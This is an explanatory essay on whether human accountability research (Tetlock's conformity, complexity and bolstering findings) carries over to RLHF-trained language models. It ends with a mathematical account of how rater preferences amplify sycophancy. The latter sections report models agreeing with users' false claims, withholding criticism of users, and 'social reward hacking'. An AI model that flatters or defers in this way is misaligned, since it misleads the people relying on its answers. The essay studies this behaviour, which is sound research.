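# Do findings about human accountability apply to trained language models?

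## How people respond when they must justify their views

In social psychology, accountability is the expectation that one will have to explain and justify one's views or decisions to someone. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1970s, and one of their best-known findings is that people who expect to justify themselves to someone whose opinions they already know tend to shift their stated views toward that person's. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, show a pattern that looks similar. After developers train them on human ratings of their answers, they tend to agree with the user, sometimes even when the user is wrong about a fact that the models otherwise get right.

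There are two ways to interpret the resemblance. One is that training recreates accountability to a known audience: the raters' preferences, once learned, supply the pressure to please, and the model's reading of its user supplies the audience's opinion. The other is that the analogy fails because a model has no social motives and does not expect to have to defend itself. Agreement alone is not enough to decide between them. But accountability has several other effects on people, under conditions that psychologists have identified fairly well, and the comparison can be tested by checking whether models show those effects too.

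### Tetlock's social contingency model

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, then at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the field its main theory in a 1985 essay. Most research on judgment at the time studied people alone in a laboratory and treated them as processors of information. Tetlock proposed also studying them as politicians with constituencies to keep happy. According to the summary in Psych Safety's *Accountability*, the essay's core assumptions are that having to answer for one's conduct is a universal feature of social life and that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to.

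The theory also assumes that people are "cognitive misers" who like to make up their minds quickly, easily and with confidence. The phrase comes from earlier work and is used in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989). How people respond to an audience then depends on whether they know its views and whether they have already committed themselves, which is why the theory is called the social contingency model.

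When people know their audience's opinion and have not yet taken a stand, the easiest course is to adopt whatever position the audience will accept, without weighing the arguments. Tetlock calls this the acceptability heuristic. It produces a conformity shift, in which people's stated views move toward those of the audience.

People who do not know their audience's opinion cannot simply adopt it. Because an objection might come from any side, they benefit from thinking through the likely ones before settling on a position. This preemptive self-criticism should make their thinking more complex.

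When people have already taken a position, backing down would make them look too timid to stand by it, so they think of reasons why they were right. This is called defensive bolstering, and it should make their thinking simpler and more one-sided.

Tetlock built the model to explain findings that seemed to contradict each other. Negotiators who had to report back to tough-minded constituents made fewer concessions and struggled to reach compromises, which looks like conformity. In other experiments, accountable subjects weighed evidence more carefully than unaccountable ones. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, decision-makers with insecure jobs and a sceptical board were the most likely to commit more resources to a failing policy. In the model, these results arise under different conditions. People can also combine strategies, so a speaker facing an unknown audience may guess at its opinion,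 shift toward that guess, and rehearse objections as well.

Tetlock had already tested part of this in 1983. Psych Safety reports that when people were accountable to someone with known liberal or conservative views, they shifted toward those views and their thinking did not become more complex, while people accountable to someone with unknown views did not shift but thought in more complex ways. The experiment did not include people who had already committed themselves to a view.

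### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock and colleagues studied all three responses in one experiment. They randomly assigned 325 people to eight conditions, about 40 to each, and had everyone consider four controversies of the time: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment.

Some subjects expected no audience. The experimenters promised them anonymity and said that researchers at another institution would analyse their answers. The experimenters told other subjects that they would later explain and justify their opinions to a fellow subject, on tape, but said nothing about who that person was. The remaining subjects heard the same thing and also learned that their partner was either consistently liberal or consistently conservative on all four issues.

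Everyone then did two tasks. They had five minutes to write down their thoughts on each issue, in confidence, and they rated each policy on seven-point scales (unfair to fair, foolish to wise, bad to good). The accountable subjects knew that their partner would see the ratings. Some subjects wrote their thoughts first and others rated the policies first, but all of them knew before either task whether they would have to justify themselves. The order therefore changed only whether people had time to think before they committed themselves.

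Two coders scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity, a scale from 1 to 7 that measures how many sides of an issue a text recognises and how well it connects them. A subject who only called capital punishment barbaric scored 1. One who wanted the death penalty for some crimes but also worried about executing innocent people scored 3. One who explained why the issue looks different to the victim and the criminal, and then supported the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt was certain, scored 5. Nobody scored 7. The coders' scores correlated at .87, and when they disagreed, the researchers used the score from the coder who didn't know the hypotheses or the conditions.

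Here are the averages across the four issues. A higher attitude score means a more liberal view.

| Order of tasks | Audience | Attitude (1–7) | Complexity (1–7) | Liberal thoughts | Conservative thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts first | None | 4.80 | 1.56 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Thoughts first | Unknown views | 4.68 | 2.05 | 1.64 | 0.89 |
| Thoughts first | Liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 | 2.00 | 0.49 |
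| Thoughts first | Conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 | 1.49 | 0.93 |
| Attitudes first | None | 4.64 | 1.64 | 2.26 | 0.71 |
| Attitudes first | Unknown views | 4.50 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 0.59 |
| Attitudes first | Liberal | 4.71 | 1.32 | 2.02 | 0.79 |
| Attitudes first | Conservative | 4.67 | 1.47 | 2.28 | 0.61 |

Among people who thought first, attitudes shifted toward the audience's views. They became about 0.7 of a point more liberal for a liberal audience and about 0.4 of a point more conservative for a conservative one, and both differences were statistically significant. Tetlock and colleagues attributed the smaller conservative shift to the liberal leanings of the subject pool, which listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. An audience with unknown views hardly changed attitudes (4.68 against 4.80). This counts against another possibility the researchers had considered, that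 people who don't know their audience's views move to the middle of the scale.

An unknown audience raised the complexity of subjects' thinking from 1.56 to 2.05. These subjects thought more complexly than both the unaccountable subjects and those facing a liberal or a conservative. The difference is reliable but modest, since a score of 2 marks the transition to seeing a second side of the question, and the typical subject had only begun to do so. Known audiences also had some effect. A second measure was the share of a person's thoughts that fell on their dominant side, where a lower share means more mixed thinking. People facing a conservative were about as mixed (0.74) as people facing an unknown audience (0.75), compared with 0.82 for unaccountable subjects.

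Accountability had the opposite effect on people who rated the policies first. Their complexity fell from 1.64 without an audience to 1.39 with an unknown audience, 1.32 with a liberal one and 1.47 with a conservative one. The drops for the unknown and liberal audiences are solid, but the drop for the conservative audience is less certain, because its reported p-value of .05 fits a one-tailed test and a two-tailed test would put it nearer .10. Without an audience, taking a stand first made no difference (1.64 after taking a stand, 1.56 before). The researchers had predicted some simplification there too, on the theory that people defend their choices to themselves. In these data, people became one-sided only when they had both taken a position and expected to justify it.

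### What the experiment leaves open about the shift

People shifted their ratings toward their audience's views only when they wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies. Those who rated the policies first gave nearly the same ratings to a liberal (4.71) as to a conservative (4.67). This timing matters for the comparison with machines. If agreeing with the audience were an automatic reflex, as the word "heuristic" suggests, the shift should have appeared in either order. People who wrote first also shifted in their confidential thoughts, listing more liberal thoughts and fewer conservative ones before a liberal audience, and the reverse before a conservative one. When Tetlock and colleagues controlled statistically for these thoughts, the shift in ratings shrank but did not vanish. They concluded that people had tried to see the issues as their partner did and had adopted some of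 that view.

The inference is reasonable, but a statistical control like this cannot prove that the thoughts caused the ratings, because a wish to agree could have produced both. The order of tasks has a rough counterpart in language models, since a developer can have a model write out its reasoning before answering or answer at once. If the human pattern carried over, writing out the reasoning first would make the model more likely to agree with the user.

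A more awkward result concerns motive. In Tetlock's theory people shift because they want approval, so those who worry most about the impression they make should shift most. The researchers measured social anxiety with a questionnaire and found next to no relation between it and the shift, with correlations below .10. Anxiety was not irrelevant to the experiment. Accountable subjects felt more nervous than unaccountable ones (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), though they also reported more fun. According to the authors, the socially anxious thought in more complex ways before an unknown audience and in simpler, more one-sided ways when they had to defend a stated position to a conservative. (The paper prints a negative correlation for the first of these relations while describing a positive one, so either the sign or the description is wrong.)

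With about 40 people in a condition, the experiment could easily have missed a correlation of .3, and the authors call for designs that deliberately recruit high and low scorers. Still, the result somewhat weakens the most obvious objection to the analogy, which is that a model feels no anxiety about how it looks and so cannot be doing what people do. Differences in that anxiety did not explain which people gave way in this experiment.

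The experiment has a bigger problem than either of these, because nobody learned the partner's views without also expecting to justify their own. Subjects who didn't know the partner's views did not shift, so knowing them was necessary, but the data don't show whether expecting to justify their own views was necessary too. A person who hears that a fellow student supports the nuclear freeze may take this as evidence that the freeze has merit, which psychologists call informational influence. Hearing it may also bring liberal arguments to mind. Both processes can occur without expecting a conversation. Normative influence, the wish for the other person's approval, would produce the same averages.

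At least one later experiment included the missing group. Participants worked on a business decision and heard that a member of their group favoured one solution, which was in fact poor. Only some expected to explain their own choice to this person. The experimenters had also primed some participants to care about getting along and others to care about being right. People conformed whether or not they expected to explain themselves, except those who were both accountable and primed for accuracy, who chose more independently and made better decisions. So hearing a view can be enough to influence people, and having to justify their choice sometimes weakens that influence.

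Accountability does have effects of its own in other settings. Tetlock and colleagues distinguish it from merely expecting to pass one's views on to a third party. That expectation makes people more prone to explain others' behaviour by their character and overlook the pressures on them, whereas accountability makes people less prone to that error. In one comparison, telling people that a judgment was important increased their overconfidence, while telling them that they would have to justify it reduced their overconfidence. An experiment on accountability therefore has to do more than mention a reader or say that the judgment is important.

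### When accountability helps judgment and when it harms it

In their review *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability can reduce cognitive biases, leave them unchanged or make them worse, depending on the cause of the bias. When people go wrong because they think too little or overlook relevant evidence, expecting to justify their views makes them take more care, and the bias shrinks. When they go wrong because they never learned a formal rule, such as a rule of probability, more effort does not help. Accountability makes a bias worse when people are using information that only seems relevant, or when the biased option is also the easiest to defend.

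In Tetlock's own experiments, accountable subjects clung less to first impressions in a mock murder case, allowed more for the situation when judging why someone had written an essay, and were less overconfident when predicting other people's answers to a personality test. In the murder case, accountability helped only if subjects knew about it before they saw the evidence.

The clearest example of harm comes from *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989), in which 160 students made predictions about strangers. One stranger, a student called Robert, was described as studying either 3 or 31 hours a week, and subjects had to predict his grades. Some subjects also learned that Robert played tennis three or four times a month, or that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In pretests, at least 80 percent of raters had judged such details useless for predicting grades. People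 still make less extreme predictions when they have these details, which is called the dilution effect, and the effect was stronger in accountable subjects than in unaccountable ones.

The accountable subjects also responded more strongly to additional information that did bear on the grades, which they would not have done if they were only playing safe by staying near the middle of the scale. Having to justify themselves had led them to use more of the information they were given without making them better at telling which of it was useful.

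According to Lerner and Tetlock, accountability reliably improves thinking only under specific conditions. People must learn that they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know the audience's views. The audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy, entitled to ask for reasons, and more concerned with how people reach a judgment than with what they conclude. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said more briefly that people need to feel answerable to an audience that they respect and whose views they do not know, with no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice," he added.

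*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 266 experiments from 1970 to 2016 and found that accountability had many desirable effects on individual decisions. It is unclear how far these results apply outside the laboratory, where 83 percent of the studies took place. About 73 percent used mostly students, and the effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals. These figures come from the review as quoted in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, which reports an attempt to repeat Tetlock's murder-case experiment in a more realistic form.

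The researchers there replaced the murder suspect with the chief executive of a bankrupt semi-public organisation. They presented 18 pieces of evidence, nine pointing to mismanagement and nine away from it, and asked for a judgment. Accountability had no effect on anything they measured among 86 students and 77 professional regulators. Debriefings suggested that this was because the announcement that someone would assess the judgments appeared among the other instructions, where participants sometimes missed or ignored it. For a third sample of 85 judges and other legal professionals, the researchers made the prospect of assessment more concrete by specifying a face-to-face discussion with peers and professors. These participants recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes when accountable, but they were no more likely to weigh the two sides against each other in connected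 prose rather than list points in bullets.

That last measure is crude, but it comes closest to integrative complexity, so the study gives stronger support to the claim that accountability makes people careful than to the claim that it makes their thinking more complex. The failure in the first two samples is also a warning for experiments on language models, where the announcement is often a single sentence in a prompt. A null result may mean only that the sentence failed to establish accountability.

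People at work also lean toward the views of a known audience. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had account managers, researchers and creative staff from advertising agencies take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead managers to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information.

### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

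Audiences can differ in what they evaluate as well as in what they think. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) discusses the choice between process and outcome accountability for agencies that employ intelligence analysts. Under process accountability, analysts answer for how they reached a judgment: whether they described their sources properly, stated their uncertainty and considered alternatives. Under outcome accountability, they answer for whether the judgment proved right. A simple model from the economics of pay can express the difference. An analyst's wage is *w* = *s* + *by*, where *s* is a fixed salary, *y* is the value of what the analyst produces and *b* is the bonus rate. Under pure process accountability, *b* is zero.

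Analysts can game either kind of accountability. Those judged on process can feign rigour to impress their superiors. Those judged on outcomes can appear more accurate by predicting easy things or by calling their errors almost right. Tetlock and Mellers also warn that rewarding analysts for satisfying the policy makers who read their work, a standard that measures neither rigour nor accuracy, may encourage "sycophantic attitude shifting" in support of politicians' flawed views of the world.

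The evidence on whether process or outcome accountability works better is mixed. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) report three studies in which people judged cases from several cues. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability on relatively simple tasks, but not on more complex tasks, in which the cues have to be read in combination.

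### Five predictions

The theory and the experiments yield five predictions about any speaker, human or artificial. The first describes the behaviour that prompted the comparison, so the other four matter more for testing the comparison.

1. A speaker who knows the audience's opinion before answering will move its stated view toward that opinion, compared with what it says when it knows nothing about the audience.
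2. The shift will depend on expecting to answer to the audience. It should be larger when the speaker must justify itself to the person who holds the opinion than when it has merely learned what the opinion is. Tetlock's theory implies this, but the 1989 design could not test it, and people also conform to views they will never have to answer to.
3. A speaker who expects to justify itself to an audience with unknown views, and has not yet taken a position, will think in more complex ways and will not shift.
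4. A speaker who must answer for a position it has already taken will produce simpler and more one-sided reasoning in its defence. Having taken the position will not be enough without the prospect of answering for it.
5. Expecting an audience to judge the reasoning will have different effects from expecting it to judge only the result.

Testing these findings on a language model requires knowing roughly how developers make one. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web and from books. They keep adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the words that actually come next in the text become more probable. Much of that text records conversations, in which people flatter each other,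 argue and give way, and a pretrained model can continue all these kinds of exchange. Given a question, however, it may answer or may just add more questions, so developers usually train it next on examples of good answers, which teaches it to respond as an assistant.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. Human raters compare two or more answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. A larger gap between two scores means a higher estimated probability that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. The raters are absent when the finished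 model talks to a user, but their preferences have shaped its weights, which stay fixed during the conversation. The model has to infer anything about that particular user from the text it receives, which is called in-context inference. Sycophancy is excessive agreement with or accommodation of the user, such as praising a weak essay because the user wrote it. In factual sycophancy, the model adopts a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject.

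## Why trained models might, or might not, show the same pattern

The claim that findings about human accountability transfer to language models could mean three things. The weakest version is that models, like people, move toward the opinion of whoever they are addressing. A stronger version is that this behaviour depends on the same conditions in both, namely whether the speaker knows the audience's views, has already taken a position and will have to defend it. The strongest is that the behaviour has the same causes, which in Tetlock's theory are the expectation of having to justify oneself and the wish for approval.

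The first claim can hold without the third. Suppose two students learn that their discussion partner supports a nuclear freeze, and both raise their own rating of the freeze from 4 to 5. The first thinks a sensible person's support is some evidence in its favour, while the second wants to avoid an awkward conversation. In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished these two kinds of influence, calling the first informational and the second normative. Normative influence is stronger in public, while informational influence can change what people privately believe. If the ratings became secret, the second student would probably go back to 4 and the first would stay at 5.

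Researchers therefore usually look for the causes by changing the conditions. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) did this with six models in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. They told each model that it privately preferred one of two fruits for display in a meeting room and that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other, and then had it vote. In one comparison, they varied whether the prompt said the ballot was named or secret, and four of the six models voted for the colleagues' choice more often when it was named. In another, they varied whether the colleagues had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, and five models voted for the colleagues' choice more often when the colleagues had.

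Bito and colleagues also examined the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.1 70B. For each added sentence, they subtracted the activity without it from the activity with it. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two differences pointed in different directions, which they take as a sign that the two kinds of conformity have distinct representations. This is thin evidence, because the two sentences differ in wording, subject and position in the prompt, so they would produce different activity in the early layers even if neither affected the vote.

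Even if models showed the same pattern under the same conditions as people, the causes could be different. A model could have learned from its pretraining text how people write when they must answer to someone, including how they adjust to different audiences, without itself expecting to answer to anyone.

### The case for transfer

Written out as premises, the case for transfer runs as follows.

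- Raters are an audience, and they have preferences about what models say.
- The reward model records these preferences, and training adjusts the language model until its answers score well.
- In a conversation, the model infers from the text what this particular user thinks.
- The model has therefore learned to please an audience and can tell what would please this one, which puts it in much the same position as a person accountable to a known audience.

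Different authors argue for different parts of this. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) summarise work that supports the first two premises, although they favour another explanation. According to the work they summarise, raters score affirming answers more highly, so training teaches models to seek approval even when the user is wrong. Some researchers call this social reward hacking. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical essay, attributes the problem to the reward itself, which it says encodes "politeness to persons, indifference to truth-conditions".

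Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, come closest to the conclusion. They draw on ingratiation theory, which the psychologist Edward Jones developed in the 1960s to describe how people win someone's approval, for instance by agreeing or leaving out criticism. In this theory, sycophancy is the gap between what someone thinks and what they tell the person they want to please. To measure that gap in seven models, the researchers used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model commented on each post twice, first as a stranger's story and then as a message from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7 percent of its critical judgments from the user, and Llama 3.3 70B withheld 46.3 percent. Changes in the other direction were far less common.

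The story is identical in both versions, so its content cannot explain the gap. But the prompts differ in more than the audience: the first includes a request for a judgment, and the second is the post with no added instruction. The scoring has only two categories, so a reply that passes no judgment counts as finding no fault. Part of the gap may therefore come from models not giving a judgment unless asked.

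Pretraining might also produce the same behaviour. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) cited early results in which larger models were more sycophantic but further reinforcement learning did not increase sycophancy. They suggested that sycophancy might be a sophisticated form of imitation. If so, models learn to adjust to an audience by imitating the people who wrote the training text, and the raters matter less than assumed above.

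Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, draw on theories of how people adjust to an audience. In Allan Bell's theory of audience design, speakers choose their style according to who is listening, and in Erving Goffman's account of social life, people manage the impression they make when others can see them. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo argue that a model does something functionally equivalent when its style changes with the audience described in its prompt, but they explicitly do not attribute intentions or awareness to it. Their argument is a version of the second claim, about conditions, and does not address the third.

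The premises also leave out a step. In Tetlock's experiments, the person who held the opinion was also the one who would hear the justification. In RLHF, the raters judge the answer and the user holds the opinion. A model that had simply learned what raters believe would lean toward the raters' opinions whoever it was talking to. For it to agree with each user, raters must prefer answers that match whatever view the request expresses, including views they don't share. If the reward model's score rises whenever an answer agrees with a view stated in the request, training will produce a model that agrees with stated views in general, including those of users the raters never met. The case for transfer depends heavily on whether raters have this preference, which is an empirical question.

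### The case against

An accountable person looks ahead to a judgment. Reinforcement learning needs no such foresight. In a simple version, the model writes an answer *y* to a request *x*, the reward model returns a score *r*, and the training program changes the weights θ by

Δθ = α (*r* − *b*) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gave to its answer, ∇ log π is the direction of change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest, *b* is the average score and α sets the size of the step. Answers that score above average become more probable, and those that score below average become less probable. Because the score comes only after the answer, a model can come to agree with users without ever representing the fact that someone will judge it.

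The argument shows that anticipation is unnecessary, but doesn't rule it out. Predicting what a grader will like is a good way to score well, so training could favour a model that makes such predictions internally.

A second argument is that human and artificial sycophancy have different causes. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, note that the word sycophancy implies someone who flatters for personal gain. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, use communication theory to develop the contrast. They accept that both kinds of sycophant agree too much and dissent too little, but they trace the human kind to deliberate self-interest and the artificial kind to training data, optimisation and design. Human flatterers also have a place in a hierarchy, steer conversations toward topics that invite praise and often perform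 in front of bystanders. A model has no rank, mostly waits for the user to state a view, and usually talks to one person.

These are real differences between a model and a courtier or an ambitious employee, but a model differs less from Tetlock's subjects, who expected to talk one-to-one with a fellow student of no higher rank and learned that student's views before writing anything. Unlike a model, the students had something at stake. Tetlock and colleagues found that accountable subjects felt more embarrassed than unaccountable ones (3.85 against 3.41 on a seven-point scale), though social anxiety did not predict who shifted.

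Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, draws the strongest conclusion from the lack of stakes. A model "has nothing to gain or lose", so any influence on it must be informational. This is a premise of Wang's auditing experiment, not a finding, and the fruit votes fit poorly with it. A named ballot gives a model no information about whether a banana would look better than an apple, yet it changed the votes of four models. These models may well have only been writing what a participant in a public vote would plausibly do, but the participant they imitate gives way to win approval, so "informational" is still the wrong word for the result. Without stakes, models cannot share the human motive, but their behaviour could still respond to the same conditions.

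The third argument is that hardly anyone calls a model to account. Writers on artificial agents tend to define accountability as a relationship, whereas psychologists define it as an expectation. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question and judge it. Because an AI system has no legal personhood, the paper treats it as a "proxy actor" whose written reasons people can audit, and presents this as a research device, not a claim about moral agency.

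*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes what an agent would have to do to participate fully in an accountability relationship. Before a task, it would plan knowing that someone might ask about it later. During the task, it would decide which records to keep. Afterwards, it would give an account, answer questions and accept a judgment, which might include an order to work differently. In the paper's example, an operator asks a rescue robot why it delivered supplies late. The robot explains that it used a two-hour-old map, as its rules allowed, and the operator changes the rule. Chatbots do little of this. A user can ask one for its reasons and get some, but the exchange doesn't change the model's weights.

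Philosophers have reached a similar point by asking whether models can assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* (2025) that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. A user who catches a chatbot in a falsehood has few ways to sanction it. Raters can apply something like a sanction, but they do so during training, and they are not the users who later catch the falsehoods.

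*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) allows that some outputs may count as assertions by proxy, made on behalf of people who authorise or adopt them, but holds that they can serve as justifications only where someone accepts responsibility. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks the proxy treatment fails and argues that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots do not really speak or our notion of responsibility must broaden. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) warns against settling such questions by definition. Even if a model produces only "quasi-assertions" because it lacks intentions, these may still work in communication as human assertions do.

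In the 1989 experiment, an announcement changed the subjects' answers before any conversation could take place. The subjects were students who had spent their lives being asked to explain themselves. A model also receives announcements in its prompt, and training might have taught it to respond to them in some of the ways that experience taught the students. Because nobody questions a model afterwards, it is not accountable in Bovens's sense, but experiments can still settle whether telling it that someone will question it changes its answer.

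### A shift without a social motive

The case against models showing the same pattern assumes that people shift because they want approval, but Tetlock and colleagues attribute part of the shift to "empathic efforts" to understand the partner's politics.

Later work gives this some support. In *The effects of perspective taking primes on the social tuning*, Skorinko, DiGiovanni and colleagues (2023) report six experiments in which participants expected to work with a partner and learned something about that person's views on women or on race. Some participants first unscrambled sentences such as "I see the world through her eyes", a task meant to encourage perspective taking. They moved their stated views toward the partner's more than the others did, whether or not the experiment gave them a reason to want to get along. The researchers think a wish to make a good impression is an unlikely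 cause, partly because participants in this kind of study learn that the partner will never find out what they believe.

The samples were small, with 44 people in the first experiment and 75 in the last. People who had unscrambled the special sentences did not report taking the partner's perspective any more than the others did, and indirect measures of attitude never showed a shift. So the experiments make it plausible that a shift can occur in people without a social motive, but they don't show how much of the 1989 result this explains.

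A language model could shift toward its user's view without any motive. People who support a nuclear freeze tend to go on to give reasons for it. A prompt that reveals the user's support therefore makes such reasons more probable in the model's continuation, and an answer built on them will lean the same way. If part of the human shift works like this, people and models share a cause. But that cause would have little to do with accountability, because knowing the audience's view would be enough to produce the shift, whether or not people expected to justify their own.

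The human process may be less mechanical than that. In *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) studied people who had tailored a description of someone to their audience. Their own memories of the person later took on the same slant, but only if the audience belonged to their own group, and their trust in the audience accounted for the difference. That trust could mean respect for the audience's judgment, which would again point toward informational influence as the explanation.

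### Agreement as a response to claims

If a model agrees with users only because it gives weight to claims in its prompt, its agreement doesn't depend on an audience either. *BASIL* (2025), a proposal for measuring sycophancy, notes that a user's opinion can be valid evidence, so a model that changes its answer after hearing it may be updating rationally. Shapira and colleagues argue this position most fully. They regard factual sycophancy as a fault in a generally useful process, in which a model revises its answer in light of new information but gives the user's bare assertion too much weight.

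One study tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. Each question included an added claim that a particular wrong option was right, and the claim's source varied. Models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. They followed a source more often as its stated record of accuracy improved. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's answer. The effect of the user's claim hardly changed when only a private grader would see the answer.

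In two smaller open models, the researchers set to zero 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers. The models then deferred to users less, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers selected weights using only outside sources, with no user opinions, about a third matched the original 1,000. Repeating the original selection with different random samples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 percent, so the two behaviours depend only partly on the same weights.

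Models still followed an unsupported claim slightly more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. This could reflect some learned deference, or models may treat a user as slightly better informed than a stranger. The researchers also found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces undue praise for a user's work or validation of a user's conduct. Their account is therefore strongest for questions of fact, while the gap that Li and colleagues measured arose when models judged the user's own behaviour. The two findings are compatible, since a model might treat a user's factual claim as evidence and also soften its criticism of the user because the user will read it.

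### What each view predicts

Both views predict that models will move toward a known opinion. If training has recreated accountability, they should move further when the person who holds that opinion will see and judge the answer, whereas the prospect of judgment should make no difference if models respond only to the statements and requests in the text.

The fourth prediction complicates the case for transfer, because the two proposed routes should lead to opposite behaviour. A model that imitates people should defend the position it has taken, but one that has learned from raters to agree with the user should drop it when the user objects. One-sided defence would therefore favour imitation as the explanation, while giving way would favour learned approval.

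For the third and fifth predictions, only an announcement that describes the audience without asking for anything can distinguish the two views. A prompt that asks for balance or careful reasoning will tend to get it under either view.

| Prediction | If training recreates accountability | If models respond only to what the text asserts or asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A known opinion produces a shift | Yes | Yes, and a credible source other than the user should produce as large a shift or a larger one |
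| 2. Expecting to answer to the holder of the opinion increases the shift | Yes | No, the shift should be the same if that person never sees the answer |
| 3. An audience with unknown views makes reasoning more complex, without a shift | Yes | No, unless the prompt asks for balance or care |
| 4. Having to answer for a position already taken makes reasoning more one-sided | Yes if models imitate people, but no if they have learned to agree with whoever objects | No, an earlier answer may affect later ones, but the prospect of judgment should not |
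| 5. Judging the reasoning has different effects from judging the result | Yes | Only where the prompt in effect asks for different kinds of answer |

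## How raters' preferences become a tendency to agree

The case for transfer assumes that raters favour answers that match the view expressed in a request. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out mathematically how this preference would pass from raters' choices into a model's answers, and when training would strengthen it. They use "sycophancy" only for agreement with a false view that the user has stated or implied. (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, who treat sycophancy as a response to claims, are a different team.)

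### From raters' choices to a trained model

The analysis begins with a request *x* and two possible answers, *y* and *y*′, from which a rater chooses one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, every answer has a score *r*, and the chance that raters prefer *y* to *y*′ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(*y* preferred to *y*′) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*t*))

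If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. A difference of 0.5 makes it 62 percent, and a difference of 2 makes it 88 percent. Developers see only the choices, so they fit a model, called the reward model, whose scores make those choices most probable.

They then train the language model to raise its average score without moving too far from where it started:

maximise (average of *r*) − (1/β) KL(π, π₀)

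Here π is the trained model's policy, meaning the probabilities it gives to its possible answers, and π₀ is the base policy, the one it had before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. Moving away from π₀ is penalised so heavily when β is small that the model barely changes, but the scores outweigh this penalty when β is large.

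This problem has an exact solution:

π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*

*Z* is the average of exp(β*r*) over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with the answer's score. In practice, training only approximates this solution. The analysis also assumes unlimited data, but real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons.

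Training on a reward can't make an answer more likely if the base model gives it probability zero, however well the answer would score. The base model must therefore already be able to produce the agreeable answers, presumably because many similar answers appeared in its pretraining data or its examples of good answers. So imitation and learned approval could both help explain sycophancy, with imitation supplying the agreeable answers and the reward then making them more common.

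### When agreement rises

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and says they think it does. The base model agrees with this false claim 30 percent of the time and corrects it 70 percent of the time. Every agreeing answer scores 1, every correction scores 0.5, and β is 2. Training multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by exp(2), or 7.39, and the weight of corrections by exp(1), or 2.72. The new weights are 0.30 × 7.39 = 2.22 for agreement and 0.70 × 2.72 = 1.90 for correction, so the trained model agrees 2.22 / (2.22 + 1.90), or about 54 percent, of the time.

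A difference of 0.5 in the scores corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer in 62 percent of comparisons. That fairly mild preference was enough to turn a model that usually corrected the user into one that usually agreed.

Real answers of each kind vary in their scores, and the general result allows for this. Let *A* be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's view and 0 if it doesn't. Then

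(agreement after training) − (agreement before) = Cov(*A*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*

The covariance, taken over the base model's answers, is positive when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(β*r*) than the others. Since *Z* is always positive, agreement rises exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward. The same result can be written as

change in agreement = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

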